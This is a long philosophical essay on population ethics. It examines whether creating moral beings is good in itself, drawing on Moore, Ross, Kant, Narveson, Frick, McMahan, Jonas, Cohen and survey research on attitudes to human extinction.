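The philosopher G. E. Moore, whose "ideal utilitarianism" the post's author cited as a forerunner, proposed a test in *Principia Ethica* (1903) for separating a thing's value from the value of everything around it. We imagine the thing existing entirely by itself and ask whether its existence would be good. *Value Theory* (2014) connects this test with a strict view of intrinsic goodness, on which a state's goodness can depend only on what the state itself is like, not on its relations to anything else.

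Moore applied the method to beauty. He imagined two worlds that no one would ever see, one very beautiful and one hideous, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. He later thought that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some feeling. The post also rejects the example, and finds no more value in a lifeless world full of statues than in any other lifeless world.

Isolated judgements can be strong without being trustworthy. One participant in the 2013 discussion imagined two dead universes, one containing a printout of every possible chess game and the other a printout with some games missing. The participant had an "absurdly strong preference" for the complete set, despite disliking chess and assuming that nobody would ever visit either universe, but suspected that this feeling might be baseless. Anyone who dismisses it needs a reason to give more weight to a similar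 feeling about moral beings.

W. D. Ross made the best-known comparison of this kind in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He imagined two states of the universe with equal amounts of pleasure. In one, everyone's actions and dispositions are thoroughly virtuous, and in the other they are highly vicious. He thought nobody could really believe that the virtuous universe was no better, and concluded that virtue is good in itself. He also considered knowledge, pleasure, and happiness in proportion to desert intrinsically good.

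Ross's comparison of a virtuous universe with a vicious one doesn't establish that creating moral beings is an end in itself. The virtuous universe is better by 10 if virtue is worth 10 and vice is worth nothing, but also if virtue is worth nothing and vice is worth −10. To support the claim, a moral world would have to be better than one with neither virtue nor vice, such as a world of mice, or of people who treat one another well out of unthinking habit.

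Equal amounts of pleasure may not be equally good, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Ross himself thought some pleasures are bad, such as pleasure in cruelty. A highly vicious population would presumably have many such pleasures. *Value Theory* mentions a broader view, that pleasure is good only when a morally virtuous person feels it. On that view, the vicious universe's pleasures are worth nothing, so the virtuous universe is better even if virtue without pleasure has no value. This is consistent with the post's author wanting moral beings to exist only if they had worthwhile lives. But it also implies that the happiness of mice is worthless, which the author did not believe.

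### Whether we only expect the moral world to go better

A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, can explain Ross's verdict differently. Virtuous people generally make one another happier, so when we picture a universe full of them, we may picture a happier one despite what Ross tells us to assume.

Ross anticipated this. Much pleasure and pain comes from nature rather than from how people behave, so we can suppose that the virtuous universe has more disease. If kindness makes each person better off by 30 units and illness takes away 30, the two universes can be equally pleasant. Ross added that the comparison would be legitimate even if we couldn't think of circumstances that would make them equal, because it is only meant to make vivid something he regarded as self-evident.

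This shows that the case is coherent, but people may still not respond to it as described. We have spent our lives learning that honest neighbours are better to live among than dishonest ones, and we may not be able to set this aside. Asking how much pleasure someone would give up for the virtuous universe doesn't help much. Suppose a woman prefers the virtuous universe when it has 95 units of pleasure and the other has 100, but not when it has 85. She may value virtue at between 5 and 15 units, or she may value only pleasure and tacitly assume that virtuous people will be about 10 units happier than she was told.

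There is less room for such assumptions if we place the two remote villages, one good from moral understanding and the other from habit, in the past. Suppose both died out long ago, and complete records show they were equally happy and lasted equally long. Someone who is still gladder that the first village existed probably isn't assuming that it went better. We do still seem to prefer the first village, though this preference feels much weaker than our preference for the virtuous universe over the vicious one. This suggests that much of the force of Ross's example comes from the badness of vice and the good that virtuous people usually do.

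### The price of lexical priority

Under the stronger axiom, the existence of moral beings has lexical priority over the well-being of non-moral ones, so no amount of that well-being can outweigh it. Suppose one world contains only a moral being with a well-being of 1, and another contains a trillion non-moral beings with a well-being of 100 each. The second world has 100 trillion times as much well-being, but the axiom implies that the first is better. This would be true even if the moral being's well-being were only 0.001. The post's author accepted this kind of result, and thought a small village of people with worthwhile lives was more worth creating than a galaxy full of mice on heroin.

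This view is even harder to accept when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent can either leave the trillion contented beings alone or destroy them for some chance of creating the solitary moral being. Let M be the value of the moral being's existence. If the value of contentment grows in proportion to its amount, M must be greater than 100n for every possible number n of contented beings, so M cannot be finite. But if M is infinite, the agent should destroy the trillion for any chance above zero, even one in a trillion trillion.

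The author suggested that some values might have diminishing returns, which offers a way out. Let W be the total well-being of the non-moral beings in a world, and let its value be

1,000 × W/(W + 1,000,000)

This value rises with each contented animal but never reaches 1,000. If the existence of moral beings adds 2,000, the axiom holds for any number of animals without requiring infinite value. The agent should now destroy the trillion animals only if the chance of creating the moral being is above about 50%.

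Awkwardly, this version makes extra animals worth almost nothing once there are enough of them. The first 10,000, at 100 each, are worth 500 in total. Adding a second trillion to a world that already has a trillion is worth about 0.000005, although they enjoy their lives just as much as the first 10,000. If the same formula covered suffering, torturing a second trillion animals would hardly matter.

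The axiom also requires every creature in the moral world to have a life worth living, so it does not apply if even a single mouse has a well-being of −0.01. Any real world with animals presumably contains some creature whose life is bad. To apply the axiom to such a world, its supporters would have to decide how much suffering can outweigh the existence of moral beings.

If some amount of suffering would outweigh the existence of moral beings, it is hard to maintain that their existence has lexical priority over pleasure. Suppose that 10,000 units of suffering would outweigh it, and that 100 units of contentment make up for each unit of suffering. A million units of contentment are then worth more than the existence of moral beings, and 10,000 animals with 100 units each would supply them. A defender of lexical priority could deny that contentment ever makes up for suffering on this scale,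 or that these values add up. But anyone who accepts ordinary trade-offs between pleasure and pain, and between pain and the existence of moral beings, will find it hard to reject trade-offs between moral beings and pleasure.

Ross similarly thought it likely that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue in value. This view was easier for him to hold because he was not a consequentialist. He believed that we have duties not to harm others and to keep our promises, as well as a duty to produce good results, so he did not have to conclude that anyone should sacrifice a trillion contented creatures to produce one virtuous one.

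### Removing one component at a time

A reader's question about a being with 19 of the 20 components of a moral system raises another problem for lexical priority. If only a being with all 20 counts as moral, one such being at 1 outranks a trillion people at 100 who lack only, say, a sense of gratitude. If 19 are enough, we can ask the same question about 18, and then 17. At some point, losing one component must turn a being whose existence outweighs any amount of contentment into one whose existence does not.

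The author replied that partial morality may be partly worth creating, which avoids this sudden drop. But if each component is worth a twentieth of a complete moral being, 21 beings with one component each are worth more than a complete one. The author suspected that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts, and we can allow for this by raising the fraction of components a being has to the fourth power. A being with 19 components is then worth 81% of a complete one, a being with 5 is worth 0.4%, and a being with one is worth 1/160,000. If a mouse's care for its young counted as one component, a trillion mice would still be worth more than six million complete moral beings. So if partial credit adds up across individuals, moral beings have priority only over creatures with no trace of morality.

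Another rule would count only the most moral being in a world, giving 100 units for each component it has. A complete moral being would still add 2,000. With the same formula for contentment, a being with 10 or more components still has priority over any number of contented creatures with none. A being with 9 adds 900, so about 90,000 contented animals at 100 each would match it. Removing one component from a complete being matters about as much as the existence of 1,100 such animals. The priority fades gradually under this rule, but the rule works only by capping the value of contentment and ignoring every moral being except the best one.

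The author defended partial credit with a ranking that most people would supposedly accept. It is best if humanity and all other life survive, worse if humanity dies out but the other great apes do not, and worst if all life on Earth dies. The author attributed this ranking to apes probably sharing some of our moral values. But someone who cares only about happiness would give the same ranking, because apes can be happy and a lifeless planet cannot. A better test is whether we would rather save apes or an equal number of equally happy tortoises.

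### What people say in surveys

Hanson thought his axiom had very strong intuitive support, and the post's author thought it extremely obvious to most people. Surveys about human extinction indirectly test whether most people agree, because humans are the only creatures on Earth that clearly know what is moral. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% of the 183 Americans surveyed thought human extinction would be bad.

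Schubert and colleagues then tested an idea of Parfit's in larger samples of 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. In each group, 66% to 92% put them in that order. Those participants also judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted people who chose the difference between the second and third as finding extinction uniquely bad. Different groups read different versions.

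| Version | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes kill people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophes kill zebras instead | 44% | 35% | – |
| Catastrophes make people sterile | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survival leads to a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

These answers fit Hanson's axiom better than the stronger one. Someone who put the existence of moral beings above any amount of well-being should think losing the last 20% matters most, because that is when moral beings disappear. In the basic version, only about a fifth of the British and American participants who gave the expected order thought so. Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that people think about the immediate victims and neglect the long-term future, and the higher figures after a reminder support this. The stronger axiom may therefore fit people's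 views better after reflection, but most people don't find it obvious at first.

People were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras than when they were humans, though nobody considers zebras moral beings. This shows that people can regard the loss of a whole species as especially bad without thinking that it has any morality. It doesn't show that people value zebras more than humans, partly because Schubert and colleagues included an animal species expecting people to think less about the immediate harm to its members.

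The utopia version comes closest to describing a better kind of society, but it combines several improvements. It has no wars or crime, which may suggest that people have become more moral, and it also has no sadness or depression, with everyone much happier. The matching description of extinction mentions the loss of all human knowledge and culture. We can't tell how much each of these details contributed to the high figures.

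*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found slightly lower support. It asked participants whether extinction within the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. In 2022, 69% of 185 Americans said it would be bad, as did 70% of 143 Chinese participants in 2023 and 66% of another 251 Americans in 2024. Between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest chose neither. Most people therefore agree with something like Hanson's axiom, but about three in ten don't, so it is not extremely obvious.

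The participants' reasons for considering extinction bad had little to do with moral capacity. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who die. Progress includes morality, but also science, art and comfort. Most participants had imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. They thought extinction would be worse if it were painful, but on average still considered it bad if it were painless, so their answers weren't only about suffering.

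Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. For someone who gave the existence of moral beings lexical priority, almost any probability should be enough if society could reduce it. When the American participants in 2024 ranked eight issues, they put preventing extinction sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The figures shouldn't be taken too literally, because in another experiment with 1,000 people, the median fell from 20% to 9.5% among those who had first considered the death of everyone in a city of a million. But even 9.5% is much higher than the threshold that lexical priority would imply.

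Surveys about creating people come closer to testing whether creating moral beings is an end in itself, since they don't involve anyone's death. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 people. Participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. They cared about a population's average happiness as well as its total, and even preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised the average. When prompted to reflect, they gave more weight to the total.

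People may also reject the Genocidal Conclusion because they care about average welfare. In the example with the mice, the average falls from 100 to 1.1 after redistribution. Someone who cares about the average would object just as much if the million newcomers were saints with lives barely worth living. To show that morality matters, one would have to find that people object more to the mice than to the saints.

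One result does hold happiness fixed. One evaluator highlighted it, according to Reinstein's summary of two evaluations of this research for The Unjournal, a project that commissions reviews of published work. In an experiment, 157 people judged whether adding one person with a neutral level of happiness would improve the world. Their average answer was 4.23, where 4 meant no change, a fairly small (d = 0.35) but statistically significant effect. The participants seem to have valued something about a person's existence besides that person's own happiness. It might have been moral capacity, but it might also have been knowledge, friendship, or simply being alive. They may also have assumed that the newcomer would be useful to others.

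People become more cautious when some of the new lives would be unhappy. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, Caviola and colleagues also asked participants what ratio of happy to unhappy people a new world would need before they would press a button to create it. The average was roughly 100 to 1. A world with 50 happy people for every unhappy one would fall short of that, even though it would contain many moral beings. This doesn't contradict the stronger axiom, which applies only where everyone has a life worth living. But it suggests that many people don't think the existence of moral beings is enough to justify creating a world that contains suffering.

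The evaluators gave several reasons for caution about these experiments. In one experiment, fewer than half the participants could tell when two populations had the same total happiness. Averages can also hide large disagreements, so a statement about what "people believe" may not match any individual's view. One evaluator thought the questions forced participants to think like utilitarians, even if they didn't accept adding up happiness. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that many people probably also value things like knowledge and beauty, but they limited their research to well-being.

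None of these surveys separates moral capacity from happiness and everything else humans have. A study could do so by describing two worlds with the same population, happiness, science and art. In one, people would treat each other well because they saw that it was right, while in the other they would do the same things by instinct. The researchers could tell some participants that the instinctive world was slightly happier, to measure how much happiness they would give up for morality. They would also need to ask which world participants expected to be happier in a hundred years, since those who named the moral one would not have accepted the levels of happiness described.

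## Whether valuing moral beings gives a reason to create more of them

The axiom in the 2013 post ranks worlds with moral beings above worlds without them, but it leaves open how many there should be. Someone who values moral beings for their own sake might want some to exist, want as many as possible to exist, or only want people to respect those that do exist, and these are three different terminal values. Suppose that three worlds differ only in how many moral beings they contain, and that each being counts as one unit for any value that depends on their number.

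| Terminal value | No moral beings | 1,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: there are some | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Number: there are as many as possible | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Respect: nobody wrongs those there are | Nobody to wrong | Met if nobody wrongs the 1,000 | Met if nobody wrongs the million |

Someone who values only that some moral beings exist has a reason to create the first ones, but has a reason to go from a thousand to a million only as insurance against extinction. If separate settlements each have an independent 10% chance of dying out within a century, one settlement leaves a 10% chance that no moral beings remain, two leave 1% and three leave 0.1%. A second settlement is therefore worth far more than a fifth, which lowers the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points.

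The aim that moral beings should exist must also include a time. If the aim is for them to exist at some point, humans have already achieved it, and nothing anyone does now can undo that. The aim gives a reason to prevent extinction only if it means that moral beings should exist from now on, for as long as possible.

Creating more moral beings may not make the world better, even for someone who cares about how good all of them are. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses Thomas Hurka's view that the value of human excellence is better measured by averaging than by adding up. Mogensen's example is Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. If moral excellence works the same way, adding a thousand decent people with a moral score of 50 to a thousand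 saints with a score of 90 lowers the average to 70 and makes the world worse, even though the newcomers are also moral beings.

Valuing respect for moral beings never gives a reason to create more of them, and if we measure respect by counting victims, an empty world is best. If people wrong one moral being in every hundred, there are 10 victims among a thousand, 10,000 among a million and none in an empty world. Most people who value respect would not conclude that the empty world is best, because they think of respect as a limit on how they may act rather than a total to improve.

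### Promoting and honouring

Pettit's *Consequentialism* (1991) calls this second attitude honouring a value, as opposed to promoting it. People promote a value when they do whatever leads to the most of it overall, and honour it when they exemplify it in their own conduct, even if the world ends up with less of it. Pettit's *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000), which calls honouring "instantiating", compares two pacifists. One refuses to use violence even when refusing will lead to more violence, while the other would fight a war to end all wars. The two kinds of pacifist often agree in practice. The Quakers and Bertrand Russell, for example, both opposed the First World War but disagreed about the Second.

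People who honour moral beings do not kill, cheat or enslave them. They can refrain from these acts whatever the size of the population, so honouring moral beings gives them no reason to increase it. Honouring may also rule out some ways of increasing it, such as killing one moral being to make room for two new ones. A person who promotes the number of moral beings would have a reason to do this.

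However, promoting a value does not require multiplying the things that have it. Pettit allows consequentialists to promote almost any value, including those that non-consequentialists honour. A consequentialist can therefore promote the existence of moral beings and be indifferent between a thousand and a million. The conclusion that there should be as many as possible requires a further premise about how their value adds up.

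Pettit also argues that honouring is less stable than it looks. Someone who thinks that everyone ought to renounce violence has a reason to want others to renounce it too, and threatening them may be the best way to achieve this. Pettit thinks that to avoid this conclusion, non-consequentialists have to say that the rightness of an act gives only the person who would do it a reason to prefer it.

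Even if he is right, people who want everyone to respect moral beings need not want more of them. If they want as few violations as possible, extra people can only add to the risk of violations. They would have a reason to create more only if they wanted as many respectful acts as possible, which is a strange thing to want, like wanting more people to be in debt so that more debts get repaid.

### Kant's ends and Cummiskey's

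Kant gave the best-known account of persons as things to honour. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he called rational beings ends in themselves. Most ends are things we want to bring about, so a carpenter who wants a cabinet has a reason to build one because it doesn't exist yet. Kant described a rational being as an end that already exists, and said we should think of it negatively, as something we must never act against.

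Parfit (2002) took Kant to mean, in part, that we must never treat rational beings in ways to which they could not consent. Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep. The lender cannot consent because the lie hides the man's intention not to repay. The test applies to whoever exists to consent or refuse. It also underlies the worry about having a child merely as a means, but it does not rank a world of a million people above one of a thousand.

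On the usual reading, Kant's ends in themselves include more than the moral beings of the 2013 exchange. The philosopher Richard Dean reports a consensus that Kant meant rational beings and not the human species, since Kant thought there might be rational beings on other planets. This reading gives moral beings a protected status, but it gives the same status to rational beings who behave badly, such as a clever swindler.

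In *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996), David Cummiskey argued that Kant's principles, applied consistently, lead to consequentialism. On his view, we treat rational beings as ends by promoting the conditions in which they can flourish and pursue their permissible aims. In exceptional cases, this can require us to sacrifice one innocent person to save more people. Cummiskey asked how concern for rational beings could forbid such a sacrifice when it would prevent greater losses.

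Weinstock (2000), in *David Cummiskey, Kantian Consequentialism*, objected that sacrificing one person to save two makes sense only if it does not matter which individuals exist as long as there are as many as possible. In that case, he argued, it should make equal sense to sacrifice one person to create two new people. Cummiskey rules this out by counting only effects on particular people, which Weinstock found "unattractively ad hoc".

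Weinstock seems to be wrong that only a concern for numbers could justify the sacrifice. Three people in danger might each have an equal claim to rescue, so two claims outweigh one. People who will exist only if we create them have no claim to rescue, because they are not in danger. A consequentialist can therefore aim to lose as few existing people as possible without aiming to maximise the number of people. Many Kantians would reject the sacrifice itself, but that is a different objection.

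In *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism* (2011), Cummiskey added that any Kantian consequentialism has to start from ends that practical reason makes necessary. Kant named two, our own perfection and the happiness of others. Neither is the existence of more people, so Cummiskey need not favour creating more rational beings unless he treats rational nature as a valuable substance to accumulate. Dean, in *Cummiskey's Kantian Consequentialism* (2000), suspects him of something close to this. He objects that Cummiskey identifies what has value before asking what a rational agent would choose, and that Kant did not think of value this way.

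"The happiness of others" is also ambiguous. It could mean that whatever other people exist should be happy, or that there should be as much happiness in total among other people as possible. The second reading again gives a reason to create more people.

### Making people happy and making happy people

Jan Narveson chose the first reading in 1967. Critics had objected that utilitarians must have as many children as possible if the children would be happy. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson answered that the classical utilitarians wanted everyone to be as happy as possible. He took this to mean that anyone who exists should be as happy as possible, which gives no reason to add people. In *Moral Problems of Population* (1973), he summed up his view by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

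He illustrated the mistake with a king who tells his subjects, the Fervians, that their general happiness is about to rise because a city of very happy Martians will join the kingdom. If there are 1,000 Fervians with a happiness of 1 each and 500 Martians with a happiness of 2 each, the average rises from 1 to about 1.33, but no Fervian or Martian is any happier. In the same way, a happy child raises the average without being happier than before birth, because the child did not exist then.

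The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart said he could not help preferring a universe of two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy beings. Narveson thought this preference was a matter of taste, like a liking for large cities. He also denied that a universe with people is morally better than one without them, at least on utilitarian grounds. He could see a possible duty to have children only if the existing population would otherwise suffer.

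Two of his arguments apply especially well to moral beings. We have a duty to keep our promises, but nobody thinks we should make as many promises as possible in order to keep them. He also imagined a universe in which everyone is perfectly happy through their own efforts, so nobody needs to help anyone. Anyone who valued occasions for doing good would have to call this universe worse than one with some sufferers to relieve. Anyone who wants as much moral conduct as possible faces the same problem, because much of what we admire in good people is a response to need, danger and temptation, and promoting it would mean wishing for more of all three.

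Narveson's conclusion about empty universes depends on his premise that every moral reason concerns somebody whom an act would benefit or harm. If the terminal claim is true, this premise is false, because the existence of moral beings is then good even if it benefits nobody. Narveson showed that a utilitarian can consistently refuse to create more people, but someone who thinks, as Ross did, that virtue is good in itself need not accept Narveson's premise.

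Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, argues for a similar view without relying on utilitarianism. He defends the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a strong reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable but no reason to create someone just because their life would be happy. He argues for the second claim as follows.

1. People's well-being matters because people matter, and not the other way round.
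2. A person matters because of properties such as having interests and being able to choose aims.
3. Someone who never exists has no properties.
4. So when someone never exists, it is of no moral concern that they are not happy.

Our reasons to make people happy are therefore conditional, like our reasons to keep promises. If we create someone, we ought to care how that person's life goes, just as we ought to keep a promise once we make it. This also explains why we should not create a life bound to be miserable or make a promise we are bound to break.

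Frick contrasts this with what he calls the Transfer Thesis, which holds that if we have a reason to increase some value among those who already exist, we also have a reason to create new individuals who will have it. He thinks this is plainly false of justice. We should treat one another justly, but we have no reason to create people merely so that they can do the same. If we did, the demands of justice would have no limit, since a perfectly just society could always do better by adding members. He thinks the same is true of honesty, loyalty, gratitude and many other values.

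These qualities are what make someone a moral being, so Frick's examples are strong evidence against valuing the number of moral beings. Hardly anyone would think that a just town of a thousand people is less just than a just city of a million. The examples are weaker evidence against valuing the existence of moral beings, because one can deny that the town needs to grow and still think it would be a loss if there were no justice anywhere. Frick also assumes that anyone who wants to promote a value accepts the Transfer Thesis, but a consequentialist who promotes the existence of moral beings accepts it only until some exist.

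The comparison with promises may also be incomplete. Keeping a promise usually only fulfils an obligation that need not have existed, but many people are glad to have been born and think that a good life does more than fulfil its creators' obligations.

### Weaker reasons to create good lives

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to utilitarianism, argues in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* (2017) that we have two kinds of reason to help people. Impersonal reasons favour there being more good lives, whoever lives them, while person-directed reasons concern particular individuals. Both kinds favour saving a child from malaria, but only impersonal reasons favour having a child, so on his view saving a life matters more than creating one. A couple who choose not to have children wrong nobody, though they pass up a chance to do some good.

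Chappell is very unsure how much weaker the reason to create a life is than the reason to save one, but would be most comfortable giving it about half the weight. Even a small weight can matter when enough lives are at stake. If creating a life counts for 1% as much as saving one, preventing an extinction that would rule out 100 billion good lives is worth as much as saving a billion people, not counting the people the disaster would kill.

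McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, also finds some reason to create good lives. If we create a happy person, her happiness is good for her, although it isn't better for her than never existing. McMahan calls this a noncomparative benefit. He thinks the reason to provide it is weaker than the reason to give an equal benefit to someone who exists anyway. But the reason not to create suffering is about as strong when the sufferer would not otherwise have existed. He ranks the reason against harming existing people strongest, followed in order by the reasons against creating people who will suffer, for benefiting existing people, and for creating people who will benefit.

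He supports this with the example of a woman whose condition means that any child she conceives now will have almost no sense of smell and will enjoy food less. If she takes medicine for six weeks first, she will have a different child with a normal sense of smell. Most people think she should wait. But the first child would have no complaint if she didn't, because that child would never have existed if she had waited. The reason to wait seems to be that the second child's life would contain more good, which can count only if the good in merely possible lives counts for something.

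Frick accepts the verdict but rejects the explanation. He holds that people who are going to create somebody have a reason to create the person who will be better off, even if they have no reason to create anybody. McMahan admits that most people agree with this more readily than with his own view, but he finds it puzzling. Suppose one possible child would have a well-being of 80 and another 70. Creating the first child instead of the second produces 10 more units of good, while creating the first child instead of no child produces 80 more. It would be odd if only the smaller gain gave people a reason to create the first child.

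McMahan's view has its own difficulties. Suppose that suffering in a new life counts twice as much as good. A life with 50 units of good and 30 of suffering is worth living, but it scores 50 − 60 = −10. A life containing only 100 units of suffering scores −200. Creating 21 people with lives worth living would then be worse than creating one person who only suffers. Philosophers call this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. McMahan thinks it may be possible to show that his view avoids it, but he counts it among the view's serious problems.

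Chappell and McMahan both support creating people whether or not others already exist, because their reasons depend on how good the new lives would be. These reasons apply to any good life, including that of a happy mouse, which is not a moral being. Moral capacity strengthens them only if it makes life better for the person who has it, perhaps by making love and friendship possible. Chappell and McMahan therefore remove one obstacle to the terminal claim by rejecting the idea that nothing about a possible person can count in favour of creating them, but they do not give a separate reason to create moral beings.

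### Keeping humanity in existence

Most people who fear extinction are not trying to maximise the population. Hans Jonas gave one explanation in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that our first responsibility is to ensure the continued existence of beings who can take responsibility, and humans are the only such beings we know of. He thought we owe this to the idea of humanity and not to future individuals, who have no right to be born. This duty requires people in general to keep having children, but it doesn't require each person to have them.

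Jonas's duty is to keep responsible beings in existence, not to increase their number, since a thousand keep responsibility in the world as surely as a million do. It binds only those who are already capable of having duties, so nobody would violate it in an empty universe, which was the first objection to Hanson's axiom in 2013. However, Jonas based the duty on the view that beings with purposes are good in themselves, and that a world with purposes is better than one without. If so, an outside creator would have a reason to fill an empty universe, so his theory of value goes further than the duty. Narveson would reject the duty, because he thought that we must fulfil our duties once they arise but have no duty to create new ones. Jonas needs his theory of value to answer this objection, and that theory is the part of his argument critics are least likely to accept.

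Samuel Scheffler starts from what people already value. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live long lives and die peacefully, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their deaths. He expects many of their activities would seem pointless. A cancer researcher or a social reformer works largely for people who will live later, and someone who keeps up a tradition wants others to carry it on. The effect would be similar if everybody became infertile and nobody died early. We seem to depend on there being future people more than we usually realise.

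This reason to keep humanity going applies only where people already exist whose projects would suffer if it ended. It requires enough successors of the right kind, since mice might benefit from medical research but could not carry on a tradition. Frick adds that the reason weakens after a few generations, as our particular projects and traditions disappear. Yet people support searches for asteroids that may not hit the Earth for thousands of years. Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that would make everyone infertile but so happy that they would not mind being the last generation. He still thought it would be wrong to take it. If he was right, the loss to existing people cannot fully explain why humanity should continue.

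Frick's own explanation is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He mentions its capacities for language, art, science and moral reasoning. When we value something this way, we normally want it to survive, but we don't necessarily want more of it. People who value an Aboriginal Australian culture want it to have members in future, without thinking it should have as many as possible.

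The philosopher James Lenman argued that if it would not be better to have more white rhinos alive at one time, it makes no sense to think it better to have more of them spread over successive generations. Gregory Kavka accepted the same parallel but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought that God should create two planets of equally happy people rather than one, and that later generations are like a second planet.

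Frick rejects the parallel because cherishing something means caring about its continuation. Jazz is valuable, and its disappearance now would be a loss, but few people regret that there was none in the sixteenth century. It also matters how a species survives, not just that it has members at each date. Frick imagines that each generation of humans lays eggs and then vanishes without trace before the eggs hatch. The species survives, but family ties, traditions and any sense of history are gone.

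On this account, keeping humanity in existence requires creating people, since individuals die. If a thousand people each live for 80 years, they need 12 or 13 births a year to keep up their numbers. But the account gives no reason to increase their number to a million, or to create moral beings in a universe that has never had any. Its answer also differs from that of the post's author in the case where everyone on Earth is about to die and a new species will evolve later. Nothing of humanity would carry over to the new species, so Frick's argument gives no reason to prefer a humanlike one.

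Mogensen doubts that Frick can combine the value of survival with neutrality about happy lives. Suppose a woman has a well-being of 5 and there are three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | The woman | A new person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Does not exist |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

If adding a happy person is neutral, C is no better than A. C is better than B, because it has more well-being, equally shared. So B can't be better than A either, although the woman is better off in B and the only other change, the added person, was supposed to be neutral. The new life has cancelled out her gain, and the billions of lives that survival requires might likewise cancel out whatever is good about survival. Frick replies to puzzles of this kind that the ranking of two outcomes can depend on which other outcomes are available. Mogensen answers that the three outcomes might come about naturally, without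 anyone having a choice between them.

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist political philosopher, gave a more general argument for keeping what exists. He thought we should be biased towards keeping a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something better. It is sensible to use a kettle only until a better one comes along, but someone who treats a friend this way does not cherish them. Suppose humanity has a value of 100 and we could replace it with kinder and wiser beings worth 120. Someone who wants the best possible moral beings should make the exchange. A conservative in Cohen's sense who gives an extra weight of 30 to keeping what we have should refuse, because the replacements would need to be worth more than 130.

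Cohen's argument supports keeping moral beings, especially the ones we have, but not creating them where there are none. A consequentialist can adopt part of it because, as Mogensen points out, a ranking of whole worlds can give extra weight to how long valuable things last. Cohen himself thought conservatism was incompatible with maximising the good.

Cohen did not want to conserve things that are bad on the whole, such as unjust institutions, so his view leaves open whether humanity should be conserved. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Mogensen adds that people who want to conserve valuable things should also care about the many species that humans are driving to extinction.

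### Creating moral beings to prevent suffering

All these arguments assume that an empty world lacks something, which Knutsson (2024) denies. He thinks that adding beings never makes things better in itself, and that the best possible population is zero. He cites Christoph Fehige, who compared a person whose every preference is satisfied to a full barrel of water. On this view, creating that person is morally neutral and each frustrated preference takes some water out, so nobody's existence can be better than neutral. Knutsson also recommends Clark Wolf's rule of ranking outcomes first by how much misery they contain and using other considerations only to break ties.

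On Wolf's ranking, only the suffering that new moral beings prevent could justify creating them. Suppose a planet's animals will endure 1,000 units of suffering, and a community of vets could relieve 400 of them. If the vets themselves suffer 100 units and accidentally cause another 50, the total falls to 750, so creating them is better on this ranking. If they could relieve only 100 units, the total would rise to 1,050, and creating them would be worse. The reason to create the vets is like a Pebblesorter's reason to want other Pebblesorters around, which is only that they make heaps, and it ends when the animals no longer need help. Knutsson might object even to creating the useful vets, because he thinks there are other reasons against creating people, namely that they cannot consent to it and that life exposes them to risk.

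The same point about animals weakens a common objection to ranking worlds by suffering alone. R. N. Smart argued in 1958 that anyone who cares only about reducing suffering should want to use a weapon that would kill all humans instantly and painlessly. Mogensen notes that other animals would go on suffering, and their suffering might be worse without anyone to relieve it. But the objection still applies if the weapon would kill every creature that can suffer.

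The suffering-focused view depends on denying that happiness can make up for suffering. Yet people seem to accept suffering for the sake of happiness within their own lives, as when someone has a painful operation to enjoy many more years. McMahan asks why good should be able to outweigh bad within one life but never in the world as a whole. Knutsson, who thinks there is no positive welfare, can answer that the patient is only avoiding worse frustration later. This answer fits an operation that relieves chronic pain better than it fits a woman who trains painfully for months to climb a mountain she had never thought of until a friend suggested it. She could have avoided both the pain and any frustration by declining.
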